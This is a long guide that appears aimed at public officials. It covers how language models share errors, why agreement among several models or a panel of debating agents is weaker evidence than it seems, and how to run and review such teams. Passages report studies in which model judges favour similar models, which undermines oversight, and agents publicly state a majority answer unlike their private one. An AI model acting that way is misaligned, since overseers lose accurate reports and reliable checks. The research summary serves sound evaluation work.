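A second model is useful as a check only if it gets different things wrong from the first. Many organisations assume that it does when they put a question to several models, trust the answers the models agree on and investigate the rest. This method catches some errors, because when two models give different answers to a factual question, at least one is wrong. But the answers they agree on contain more errors than most people would expect.

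### How often models share an error

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which covers more than 350 models, used two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to measure how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option when both answered wrongly.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Average share of matching wrong answers | Share if models picked wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
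| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The random share is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. It is easy to exceed on both leaderboards because some wrong options are more plausible than others. On Helm, 97.5% of model pairs exceeded it, as did every pair on Hugging Face.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* includes a question about a law that makes new candidates collect five times as many signatures as people who have run for office before. None of the 71 models chose the correct answer, D. Of the six answers displayed, five were B, from models made by four different companies, so anyone who had consulted those five models would have seen complete agreement on a wrong answer.

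More accurate models made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes were more alike, even when the models came from different companies. On Helm, the rate at which two models gave matching wrong answers was about 5.5 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy, but only 2.2 points higher when the same company made both. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure.

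Those results come from models released up to 2024 or shortly afterwards. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication on newer models. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among 330 mathematics problems, there were 17 that every model got wrong (5.2%). Among 63 hard programming problems given to 18 of the models, there were 5 that all 18 got wrong (7.9%).

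Whether the questions came with answer options made a large difference. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was always right. Chen then removed the options from 79 science questions and had the models write their own answers. On 10 of them (12.7%), every model failed. Writing a report is more like the second task, because the model has no options to choose from. However, the counts are small, and a panel of five models graded the written answers. Even when every model fails, their wrong answers may differ, and that disagreement would alert a reader.

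When several models all get a yes-or-no question wrong, they must have given the same answer. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that four models answered 3,000 such questions about the world's writing systems and that all four were wrong on the same 172 (5.7%).

Models also share errors when they estimate numbers or make forecasts. Researchers measure this with a correlation, which is 0 if two models' errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together exactly. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when 15 small models made rough numerical estimates, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the effect of extreme values.

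Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. This figure exaggerates their similarity because Spiro measured each model's error from the same yes-or-no outcome. Two forecasters who always gave forecasts close to 50% would have highly correlated errors even if their forecasts were otherwise unrelated.

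Asking one model the same question repeatedly is an even weaker check. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants in a graduate computing course asked models in the GPT-4.1 family advanced science and mathematics questions, repeating each question 50 times. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a science question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Newer models would get more of these questions right, but repetition still mainly measures how consistent a model is.

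### What two matching answers are worth

In an invented example, two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of questions, and their wrong answers would match on a third of those, or 1.3% of all questions. Both would be right on 64%. Of the answers they agreed on, 1.3 ÷ (64 + 1.3), or about 2%, would be wrong.

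Now suppose that both models are wrong on 12% of questions and that their wrong answers match 60% of the time, as on Helm. They agree on a wrong answer for 7.2% of questions and on the right answer for 72%. About 9% of the answers they agree on are wrong. The table separates the two changes:

| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Wrong answers match more often | Models fail on the same questions | Both changes |
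|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 640 | 720 | 720 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 13 | 24 | 40 | 72 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 27 | 16 | 80 | 48 |
| One right, one wrong | 320 | 320 | 160 | 160 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 2.0% | 3.6% | 5.3% | 9.1% |

Agreement is still useful here, since it lowers the chance that an answer is wrong from 20% for one model alone to 9%. But it would be a mistake to assume that the models err independently, which would put the risk at only 2%. Each model makes 200 errors, and the other repeats 72 of them instead of 13, so comparing their answers doesn't reveal those 72.

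The 12% is an assumption, but it is within the range that researchers have measured. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to calculate how often two models with error rates p and q fail together, if the correlation between their errors is r:

> share of questions both get wrong = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p)) × √(q(1 − q))

If two models each have an error rate of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both are wrong is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12. Chen measured average correlations of 0.25 to 0.53 on different tests. In the example, correlations in that range would make about 7% to 9% of the agreed answers wrong.

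Reviewers often ask models whether a claim is true. Because the answer is yes or no, two models that are both wrong always agree. If two models are both right on 72% of such questions and both wrong on 12%, then 12 ÷ (72 + 12), or about 14%, of their agreed verdicts are wrong.

### What five opinions are worth

People tend to trust a conclusion more as the number of models behind it grows. A formula from survey statistics shows how little the extra models may add. If n opinions are equally reliable and every pair has the same correlation r between its errors, then:

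> equivalent number of independent opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If an official asks five models for a forecast and the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.6, the average of the five forecasts is about as informative as 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5, independent forecasts.

| Opinions | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
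| 5 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

When the models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, five models count as about 1.5 independent opinions, and adding more models cannot raise that above 1.7. Adding one equally reliable opinion with unrelated errors would raise it to 2.5. To get this benefit, the official must give the five models together about one and a half times the weight of the new opinion, rather than five times.

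In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven companies. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

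All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Unanimity was still informative, because the majority was wrong on 36.9% of the pairs where at least one model disagreed. A reviewer could reasonably check the disputed answers first, but unanimous answers that matter to the decision need checking too.

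The vote of all nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. In two other sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Chen found that in groups of three models, a majority vote was on average 2 points less accurate than the group's best member on easier questions and 10 points less accurate on harder ones, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. An organisation that knows from its own tests which model is best may therefore lose accuracy by letting others vote.

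A vote among models can't succeed on a question that every model gets wrong. In Chen's mathematics test, all the models failed on the same 5.2% of problems, so no vote could be right on more than 94.8%. Chen also shows that the correlation between pairs of models isn't enough to predict this limit. A standard calculation from those correlations predicted that all the models would fail on only 2.1% of the problems.

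### Whether good models should agree anyway

Two models agree whenever they are both right, so a high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show that models copy one another's mistakes. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would agree on at least 81% of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* therefore counts only the questions that both models got wrong. Goel and colleagues subtract the agreement they would expect by chance, given the models' accuracy.

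When models agree on an answer that is marked wrong, the answer key may be at fault. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same option that the key marked wrong. For six of the seven, the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct.

Bad answer keys explain the extreme cases but not the general pattern. Every pair of Bradley's 37 models shared wrong answers more often than they would by chance, and Bradley concludes that the key is right for most questions. In the study of numerical estimates, the researchers flagged 5.5% of the answers in their key as possible errors. Removing those items changed the average error per item by only 5.3%.

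When several models contradict a source, the reviewer should check the source for an error, like the wrong year for Estonia's entry to the European Union in the invented flood survey. The models' agreement is a reason to check the date, but the reviewer needs a better source, such as the accession treaty, to correct it.

### Models as judges of other models

When one model grades another's work, the similarity between them affects the grades. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to difficult questions, without giving the judges the correct answers. They measured how similar each judge was to each model by comparing their answers to multiple-choice versions of the questions.

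All nine judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves. This was partly deserved because the more similar models were often more accurate, but the link remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions, getting 51% right compared with 41% for the smaller Qwen model.

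Shared mistakes can bias a model's judgments of other models even if it has no preference for familiar writing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. The model acting as judge gave credit for mistakes it shared, so it overrated models weaker than itself. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed.

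If the judge has the source passages, it can check the claim against something outside its training, but staff should still test the judge as they would any other verifier.

Gorbett and colleagues describe another check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. A reviewer turns a claim into two opposites, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", and asks a model about each separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. In the worst case in their tests, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check alone proved that at least 11% were. Their test sets contained far more false claims than a normal report would.

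The check misses models that are consistently wrong. If two models both accept that 61 is larger than 72 and reject that 72 is larger than 61, their answers look the same as confident, correct ones.

### Similar options, scenarios and risks

Some parts of a report, such as policy options, scenarios and lists of risks, have no correct answer to check against. The concern there is that models' answers will be too alike. The October 2026 version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the best-known attempt to measure this. Jiang and colleagues collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, 15.2% of which asked for brainstorming or ideas. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these requests and present detailed results for 25 models, which answered each of the 100 requests 50 times.

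To compare the answers, a program converted each one into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Identical texts have a similarity of 1. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, while answers from different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Some answers shared whole phrases, and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

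Comparison with answers to unrelated requests makes the effect look larger than it is, because answers to one request share a subject and a format even when their ideas differ. When two answers to the same request had clearly different ideas, Schaeffer and colleagues found that their similarity was typically 0.70 to 0.72. A real effect remained, because pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs. The October 2026 version notes that the unrelated answers only illustrate the scale and are not a matched baseline.

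The two studies give a reason not to treat similar lists from different models as evidence that the lists are complete. If three models all name flooding, cyberattack and power failure as the main risks to a hospital, a fourth risk may be missing from all three lists because models seldom mention it. Neither study tested policy options or risk lists, or compared models with people, so they don't show that three models will miss more risks than three analysts.

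An official who wants unusual options should ask for twenty rather than the best three and select from them afterwards, because a longer list can bring out less common ideas. In the metaphor experiment described in the first section, some models offered several metaphors instead of one. Of the 37 things to which the models compared time, 26 appeared only in those longer answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried different prompt wordings, such as telling the model to consider what most models would write and then choose something else. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase, so rewording the prompt alone is not a reliable way to complete a list.

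### Why models resemble one another

Researchers usually suggest three causes of agreement between models: shared training data, similar training on human preferences, and training on other models' outputs. The evidence for each is indirect, because none of these studies changed one cause while holding the others fixed.

Shared training data is the most obvious possible cause of shared errors. Developers all train on large parts of the public internet, so a misconception that is common there can reach every model. Spiro compared the topics on which models and human forecasters erred. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters erred on much the same topics as the models (a correlation of 0.87), which is consistent with models having learned biases from human writing. But the comparison used only five topics, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

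Preference training may narrow the range of answers a model gives. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* cites research by Wu and colleagues in which a model's code varied less than the code in its training data, and code from models trained on human feedback varied least. Ding found that GPT-4.1 repeated its answers more consistently than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini without being more accurate, and suggests post-training as a possible reason. Both results concern one model repeating itself, so they don't show that preference training leads different companies' models to the same wrong answer.

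The third cause includes distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Jiang and colleagues mention contamination by model-written text as a possible reason for the shared phrases, but say the causes remain unclear. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, also suspect distillation, but call this their intuition.

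Models may also share components that a buyer can't see. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Two Meta models, one based on the other, matched on 97%. The Google and Writer models may therefore have a common origin, though the match doesn't prove it.

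Difficult questions could also lead models to make the same errors without any common training, but they explain only a small part of Kohli's results. The panel was 22 percentage points less accurate than independent voters would have been. Differences in difficulty, judged by how much people disagreed, accounted for 7% to 14% of this gap.

### Adding independence

Using models from different companies is the easiest step, but it achieves little. In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the closest. Gorbett and colleagues studied readings of the internal activity of 15 open-weight models. With one method, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With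 another method, that share rose slightly.

Choosing models by measured differences works somewhat better. Tieman and Markou compared how 38 models wrote their answers to unrelated requests by testing how well a compression program could shorten two models' answers together. They then chose groups of five models that differed most by this measure. Majority votes by these groups were wrong on 11.4% of questions, compared with 12.7% for other groups of equally capable models.

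The models should also be about equally good. When Chen compared three different models of similar quality with three answers from the best single model, the three models together were 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average.

A department can use its own test to measure how often two models get the same questions wrong. If each model gets 30 of 300 questions wrong and their errors are independent, both should miss about three of the same questions. If both miss 15 of the same questions, the second model fails on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and the department should look for another kind of check. The models must also answer separately, so that one model's answer doesn't influence the other's.

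More independence comes from changing what the answer is based on. Two models that read the same misleading document can make the same mistake even if their training has nothing in common. The table shows what each kind of check still shares with the first model's answer:

| Check | What it shares with the first answer |
|---|---|
| The same model again | Training, and usually the sources |
| Another company's model with the same documents | The documents and probably much of the training data |
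| Another model that does its own search | Probably much of the training data, and any pages that both find |
| A calculation from the original records | Any errors in the records |
| An expert who answers before seeing the models' work | Any mistaken beliefs common in the field |

These entries follow from how each check works, not from an experiment that compared the checks. The calculation uses a different method as well as a different source. In the flood briefing, a spreadsheet would correct the ratio from 3.5 to 2.3, no matter how many models had repeated the wrong figure.

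Some evidence suggests that people's errors overlap less than models' do. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. This estimate may favour people, because Kohli drew the panels' answers from the same pool that defined the right answer. In Spiro's study, the combined forecast of a community of practised forecasters had a Brier score of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models (lower is better).

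Before reading anything the models produced, the expert should write down an answer, the reasons for it and what would change it. Otherwise the expert may start from the models' framing and consider only the options they listed. The department also has to ask the expert not to consult a model. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online for comparison, but did not use them as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

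In the flood case, several models might agree that staff shortages explain the missing plans. If they all worked from the same survey and staffing list, the finding still rests on one comparison. A civil protection officer who has worked with the municipalities could offer an explanation that appears in neither document. Officials could also ask a random sample of the 42 municipalities without a plan why they have none. Their replies would be new evidence about the cause, which another model reading the same two documents couldn't provide.

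## Running teams of agents without false consensus

In some systems, several agents, often copies of one model, discuss a question before they report. Each agent writes an answer, reads the others' answers and revises its own over two or more rounds. The system then reports the answer they agree on, takes a vote or has another model choose. Discussion lets an agent that has found the decisive document correct the others. But a wrong majority can also lead that agent to drop its correct answer, which adds to any errors the agents shared before the discussion.

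### Debate against voting

In early work, Du and colleagues found that debate between agents improved factual accuracy and reasoning on benchmark tasks, according to *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026). *POIROT* also cites later work in which one agent with a strong prompt did as well as the best discussion methods on most reasoning tasks, and debate did not reliably beat combining answers that agents had produced separately.

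*Debate or Vote* (2025) gives a mathematical reason why debate alone may not make agents more accurate. In its model, an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, which means that its expected value stays the same from round to round. If an agent starts out 60% sure of the right answer, reading the other answers may move it to 75% or 45%, but the average over many debates stays at 60%. A vote still helps because independent mistakes partly cancel out. If five agents are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 84% of the time.

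The result assumes that the agents are alike and exchange information equally. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate converges on the truth if it has a correct starting point. The two proofs rest on different assumptions, so neither can predict how a particular team will behave.

Agents also change their answers for reasons unrelated to the debate. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave five GPT-4o agents multiple-choice questions on which they disagreed. When the agents reconsidered without seeing any other answer, 37% of the answers changed. Of the answers that stayed the same, 29.3% switched to another agent's choice once the agents saw what the others had picked. Reading the others' full reasoning made individual agents more accurate, but it improved the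 majority vote no more than reconsidering alone did, and it used 57% more tokens.

GPT-4o is an old model, but any fair test of debate still needs to compare debating agents with agents that get a second attempt without seeing other answers. On questions like these, every agent has the same information, so a department loses little by voting instead of discussing. Discussion is more useful when the agents have read different documents.

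### When discussion can overturn a wrong majority

*Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models when discussion beats a vote. The model's two main quantities are a single agent's accuracy without discussion and the withholding rate, which is how often an agent that disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer instead of its own.

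If most agents are right at the start, a vote gives the right answer and discussion has little to add. If most are wrong, the team can recover only while the withholding rate is below a critical value:

> critical withholding rate = net correction ÷ (net correction + internalisation)

Internalisation is the chance that an agent stating the majority's answer also adopts it as its own. Net correction is how much more often agents facing dissent change from a wrong answer to a right one than the reverse.

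Suppose four agents must decide whether a municipality of 12,000 people can apply for the invented Estonian grant for flood plans. Agent A has read the grant notice, which limits the grant to municipalities with fewer than 10,000 inhabitants, and answers no. The other three have read a news summary that omits the limit, and answer yes. A vote would give the wrong answer by three to one.

Mansuri and colleagues illustrate their model with values that suit this team. An agent that withholds its answer adopts the majority's answer half the time. An agent that states its own answer reconsiders with a probability equal to the share of visible answers that contradict it. When it reconsiders, it settles on the right answer 80% of the time. Net correction is therefore 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the critical rate is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%.

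Working through one exchange gives the same figure. Agent A sees three answers that contradict its own. If it withholds its answer, it has a 50% chance of staying right. If it speaks up, it reconsiders and has an 80% chance of staying right. Each of the others then sees one contrary answer among three, so it reconsiders a third of the time and has a 27% chance overall of becoming right. That makes an average of 0.8 corrected agents among the three. If Agent A withholds its answer, the others see no dissent and don't reconsider.

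| How often Agent A withholds | Chance that Agent A is still right | Other agents corrected, on average | Right agents after the exchange, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.64 | 1.38 |
| 55% | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.72 |

The team began with one right agent, so it improves on average if the value in the last column is above 1 and gets worse if it is below 1. The formula strictly describes a very large team, and in a team of four, chance can decide any single discussion. Agents who reconsider must also reach the right answer more than half the time. If they did so only half the time, net correction would be zero, and the team would not improve on average even if Agent A always spoke up.

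To test the model, Mansuri and colleagues ran nine language models as five-member hiring panels on 120 tasks. A shared briefing favoured the weaker candidate, and the agents could tell that the other was stronger only by combining their private notes. In each of three rounds, every agent made a public recommendation, could disclose one note, and gave its answer privately in response to a separate query. The further a panel's withholding rate exceeded its critical rate, the less discussion improved on a vote. The pattern held on two of three other benchmarks but was unclear on the third, where agents moved from right to wrong answers more often than from wrong to right.

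Instructing agents to "State your honest answer even when it contradicts everyone else" reduced withholding and increased the gain from discussion. Telling them that the team valued agreement had the opposite effect.

In a follow-up with four models, the researchers overrode the agents' public answers. Making every agent state the majority's answer nearly eliminated the gain, which is good evidence that withholding causes the loss. Making every agent state its private answer helped only GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models already gave the same answer publicly and privately.

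The measure of withholding also counts rounds in which new evidence persuaded an agent to join the majority, so it doesn't measure withholding alone. The model predicted too few recoveries from a wrong majority. The recoveries it missed happened when private evidence reached the whole team, which the model doesn't represent. In the grant example, giving all four agents the notice at the start would probably help more than urging Agent A to speak up.

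In all six models on which the researchers tested this, agents gained more from discussion when step-by-step reasoning was off or at its lowest setting. With reasoning on, agents generally adopted the majority's answer more readily and tended to disclose evidence for their own choice. Soffer and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning halved conformity, but their models answered self-contained questions and had no evidence to share. These results don't justify a general rule about reasoning in teams.

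### Conformity between agents

Seeing other answers before committing to one can make a team of agents much less accurate. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had agents review failed runs of their own system and vote on which component had caused each failure. Each agent wrote an assessment, then either voted at once or read the others' assessments first. Across three models and three sets of failures, reading first lowered the accuracy of the combined vote by 12.9 percentage points on average. It also made unanimous votes more common in all nine combinations of model and failure set.

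Most of the loss came from a simulated trading system, where accuracy fell by 49 points for two models and 12.7 for the third. The system's data feed contained a conspicuous but harmless anomaly. Agents voting alone usually picked the real fault, but after reading that many others suspected the agent that used the feed, they added that agent to their votes. In the other six combinations, the changes were small enough to be due to chance. A further phase, in which the agents questioned one another, removed most of the unanimity. But the final votes were never significantly more accurate than the independent ones, and in four combinations they were significantly less accurate.

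Conformity also depends on how the system describes the agents to one another. In the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, the conformity rate was 13.3% without labels, 17.4% when the prompt identified the other agents as AI assistants like the model itself, and 19.6% when it called them safety-aligned. Labelling them as human had no clear effect (11.8%). A department can remove model names, roles and credentials from the messages that agents exchange.

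Agents can also agree without conforming to one another. Shao's groups of models replayed discussions by human groups and reached full consensus more often than the humans did. Shao also ran the discussions with the agents' messages hidden from one another. The rate of full consensus fell from 87.0% to 31.0% for agents without reasoning, but only from 100% to 91.0% for agents with reasoning. The reasoning agents were all copies of one model, and they mostly reached the same answer separately.

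When Shao replaced the letters and numbers in the logic puzzle with ordinary words, 98.7% of the reasoning groups still reached full consensus, and 74.0% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

A unanimous result may also hide disagreement inside the models. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked agents questions such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands?" and read their internal activity as they answered. In all four models tested, agents that gave in to a majority still represented the country behind their original answer. This doesn't prove that an agent privately held to its first answer, since it could work out the country again from the question alone.

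Early agreement is common in debates that fail. Pitre and colleagues ran 7,300 tasks, and 3,543 ended in a wrong answer. Of these failures, 3,211 lasted more than one round, and the researchers found premature consensus in 1,913 of those (59.6%). The comparison of 71% with 20% in the first section excludes the programming tasks and weights the remaining failures to match 500 successful debates.

That comparison probably exaggerates the danger. The instructions for labelling the failed debates presupposed a failure, whereas the model that labelled the successful ones was not told the outcome. The researchers also had a model label 304 debates without telling it the outcomes. Half had reached the right answer and half the wrong one, on the same questions. The model found premature consensus in 134 debates, divided almost evenly between those with right and wrong answers. On this evidence, premature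 consensus is a poor guide to whether an answer is wrong.

The debates tended to keep the majority they started with. Those that started with a wrong majority ended on the right answer only about a third of the time, while those that started with a correct majority ended on a wrong answer about 9% of the time. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Giving the agents access to relevant documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that required combining several facts.

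### Facts lost in discussion

Agents may drop good evidence as they talk. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked individual facts through discussions of 710 moral dilemmas and 1,044 news stories. They split each background text into atomic facts and labeled a fact critical if it could affect the answer. Each agent received some of the facts and an opening position. The agents then discussed the issue for three rounds, with instructions to keep the facts and details they knew as far as possible.

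The agents' opening statements together contained practically every critical fact. After three rounds, between 22% and 72% of them had disappeared from all the agents' statements, depending on the model, the subject and which agents could read one another. The table shows the results for news stories when every agent could read every other:

| Model | Critical facts left after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
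|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 66% | 44% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 73% | 65% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 92% | 80% | 72% |

Each agent had to fit its view into one paragraph, so some loss was likely anyway. But when GPT-4.1 agents revised their own paragraphs for three rounds without reading each other's, they lost only 19.2% of the critical facts.

Agents tended to keep general statements and drop specific ones. In the grant example, they would probably keep the true statement "The ministry helps municipalities pay for flood plans" but could drop the limit of 10,000 inhabitants, which the answer depends on.

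Wan and colleagues also tested the effect on judgements. They took 100 moral dilemmas on which human judges agreed, and considered those that a single model had judged correctly from the full text. After a discussion, the agents' majority was wrong in 19.2% of these cases. (The share of facts lost without discussion was also 19.2%, by coincidence.) Because the single model had judged all these cases correctly, discussion could not improve on it, and the result doesn't show how many of the model's mistakes a discussion would have corrected. The agents also started with partial evidence and assigned positions, so lost facts may explain only some of the errors.

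A team may also become easier to mislead as its evidence shrinks. When one agent received false information and the others had true but partial evidence, 58.9% of the final outputs contained the falsehood. GPT-4.1, which ran the agents, identified all of these falsehoods when given the whole article.

Teams of different models lost facts more slowly. After three rounds on the news stories, teams of GPT, Gemini and Qwen models still had 60% of the critical facts, compared with 36% for teams of three GPT versions. Wan and colleagues also proposed a shared evidence ledger, a list of facts kept separately from the agents' summaries, but did not test it. In the hiring experiment, every note an agent disclosed stayed visible to the whole panel, much as it would in a ledger, but Mansuri and colleagues did not compare this with a version in which notes could disappear. The benefit of such a list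 is therefore still unmeasured.

### The assigned devil's advocate

Janis recommended that committees have someone play devil's advocate, and it is easy to give an agent this role. The best evidence that dissent helps comes from people. In Solomon Asch's experiment, people went along with a wrong majority on about 32% of trials, but on only 5.5% when one other person gave the right answer. For debates between models, *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that reversals of a wrong consensus were infrequent but contributed most to accuracy.

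Wang and Kuang (2026), in *Beyond One User and One Model*, argue that when a human team works with a model, the system should routinely raise objections, because contradicting a senior colleague is risky. The argument would apply to a junior analyst who doubts a draft that the director likes, though the paper presents no measurements.

Models don't respond to an ally as people do. Soffer and colleagues tested models against a wrong majority from the model's own group, with and without an ally who gave the right answer. Conformity was 16.7% without an ally. It stayed practically the same, at 16.4%, when the ally belonged to the model's group, but rose to 21.4% when the ally belonged to the other group. The rise was no longer significant when the models reasoned step by step. Earlier experiments they cite had conflicting results. In one, a single correct ally increased conformity in most models,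 while in another, even a dissenter with a different wrong answer reduced it.

Assigning agents roles or personalities has also had disappointing results. Pitre and colleagues found that explicit roles, including a sceptic in some teams, had no detectable effect on failures, although they did not test the sceptic alone. When Wan and colleagues told agents to be stubborn, the teams kept more of their disagreement but hardly more of their facts. Hao and colleagues found that a general measure against conformity suppressed both good and bad changes, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

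An agent required to object must argue for a fixed conclusion, and demanding facts from models arguing this way has made them less accurate. The agent may invent a weakness in a sound finding. A devil's advocate is therefore more useful for finding overlooked evidence than for judging the answer. It should start after the other agents have recorded their first answers, quote a source passage for each objection, and have no vote. These precautions are sensible but have not been tested.

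### A procedure for a team of agents

If all the documents fit into one agent's input, one well-instructed agent or a vote among separate answers is usually enough. A team makes more sense when the material is too long for that and the agents have to divide it. The official who sets up the team can then take these steps:

1. Have each agent write a sealed first answer, with its reasons and sources, before it sees anyone else's. Save these answers where no agent can change them.
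2. Keep a shared evidence list. Each entry gives one fact, its source and the exact passage. Agents may add entries or dispute them, but nobody may delete, merge or shorten one. A program should store the list and show it in full in every round.
3. Set the number of rounds in advance, for example two. Remove labels from the agents' messages, and tell the agents to state their honest answers even if all the others disagree.
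4. Stop after the last round, whether or not the agents agree. Collect each agent's final answer separately.
5. Compare the final vote with a vote on the sealed answers.
6. Record any minority view in the words of the agent that held it, with the evidence it cited. Include views that an agent gave up during the discussion.

Only some of these steps have direct experimental support, and none of it comes from policy reports:

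| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Sealed first answers | Tested on finding faults in agent systems, with large gains on one of three sets of failures |
| Shared evidence list | Proposed for agents, but not tested as a remedy |
| Instruction to state dissent | Tested on tasks in which each agent held different evidence |
| Fixed number of rounds | Supported indirectly by experiments on stopping and on lost facts |
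| Vote as comparison | Used by researchers to measure whether discussion helped |
| Recorded minority view | Borrowed from human groups |

The stop rule prevents ending a discussion as soon as the agents agree, or continuing it until they do. Continuing after agreement rarely brings out new dissent. When Shao disabled early stopping, full consensus stayed at about the same level (without reasoning, 87% compared with 86%; with reasoning, 100% compared with 96%). In Wan and colleagues' experiment, more rounds also gave the agents more chances to lose facts. Two rounds give agents time to answer one another's evidence, but no experiment has established the best number of rounds.

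The minority record follows the practice of courts and committees that publish dissenting opinions. A note of dissent in the report itself is harder to overlook than a separate memorandum like Schlesinger's. It also preserves a correct answer that a team has argued itself out of. This happened in 13.5% of Pitre and colleagues' debates, while a correct minority won the others over in 5.8%.

The comparison of votes then determines what a person needs to check:

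| Result | What the official does |
|---|---|
| The two votes agree | Treats the discussion as no extra confirmation and checks the evidence as usual |
| The votes differ, and an entry on the evidence list explains the change | Opens the source of that entry before accepting the new answer |
| The votes differ, and no entry explains the change | Accepts neither answer until a person has judged the evidence |
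| The final vote is split | Reports both positions with their evidence |

In the grant example, the sealed vote is three to one for yes. Agent A adds the passage that limits the grant to municipalities with fewer than 10,000 inhabitants, and by the second round all four agents answer no. The official opens the notice, confirms the limit and uses the new answer. If Agent A had given in and answered yes, both votes would have favoured the wrong answer. But its first answer would still appear in the minority record, and the passage that contradicts the majority would still be on the evidence list.

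## Reviewing and releasing a report

Every check on a model's draft ends with a person comparing a claim with a source and deciding whether to accept it. That person may have automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result: acting on wrong advice and missing problems the machine didn't flag. A biased reviewer may approve a false claim, or fail to notice that the draft omits the best policy option.

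### How often people miss a model's errors

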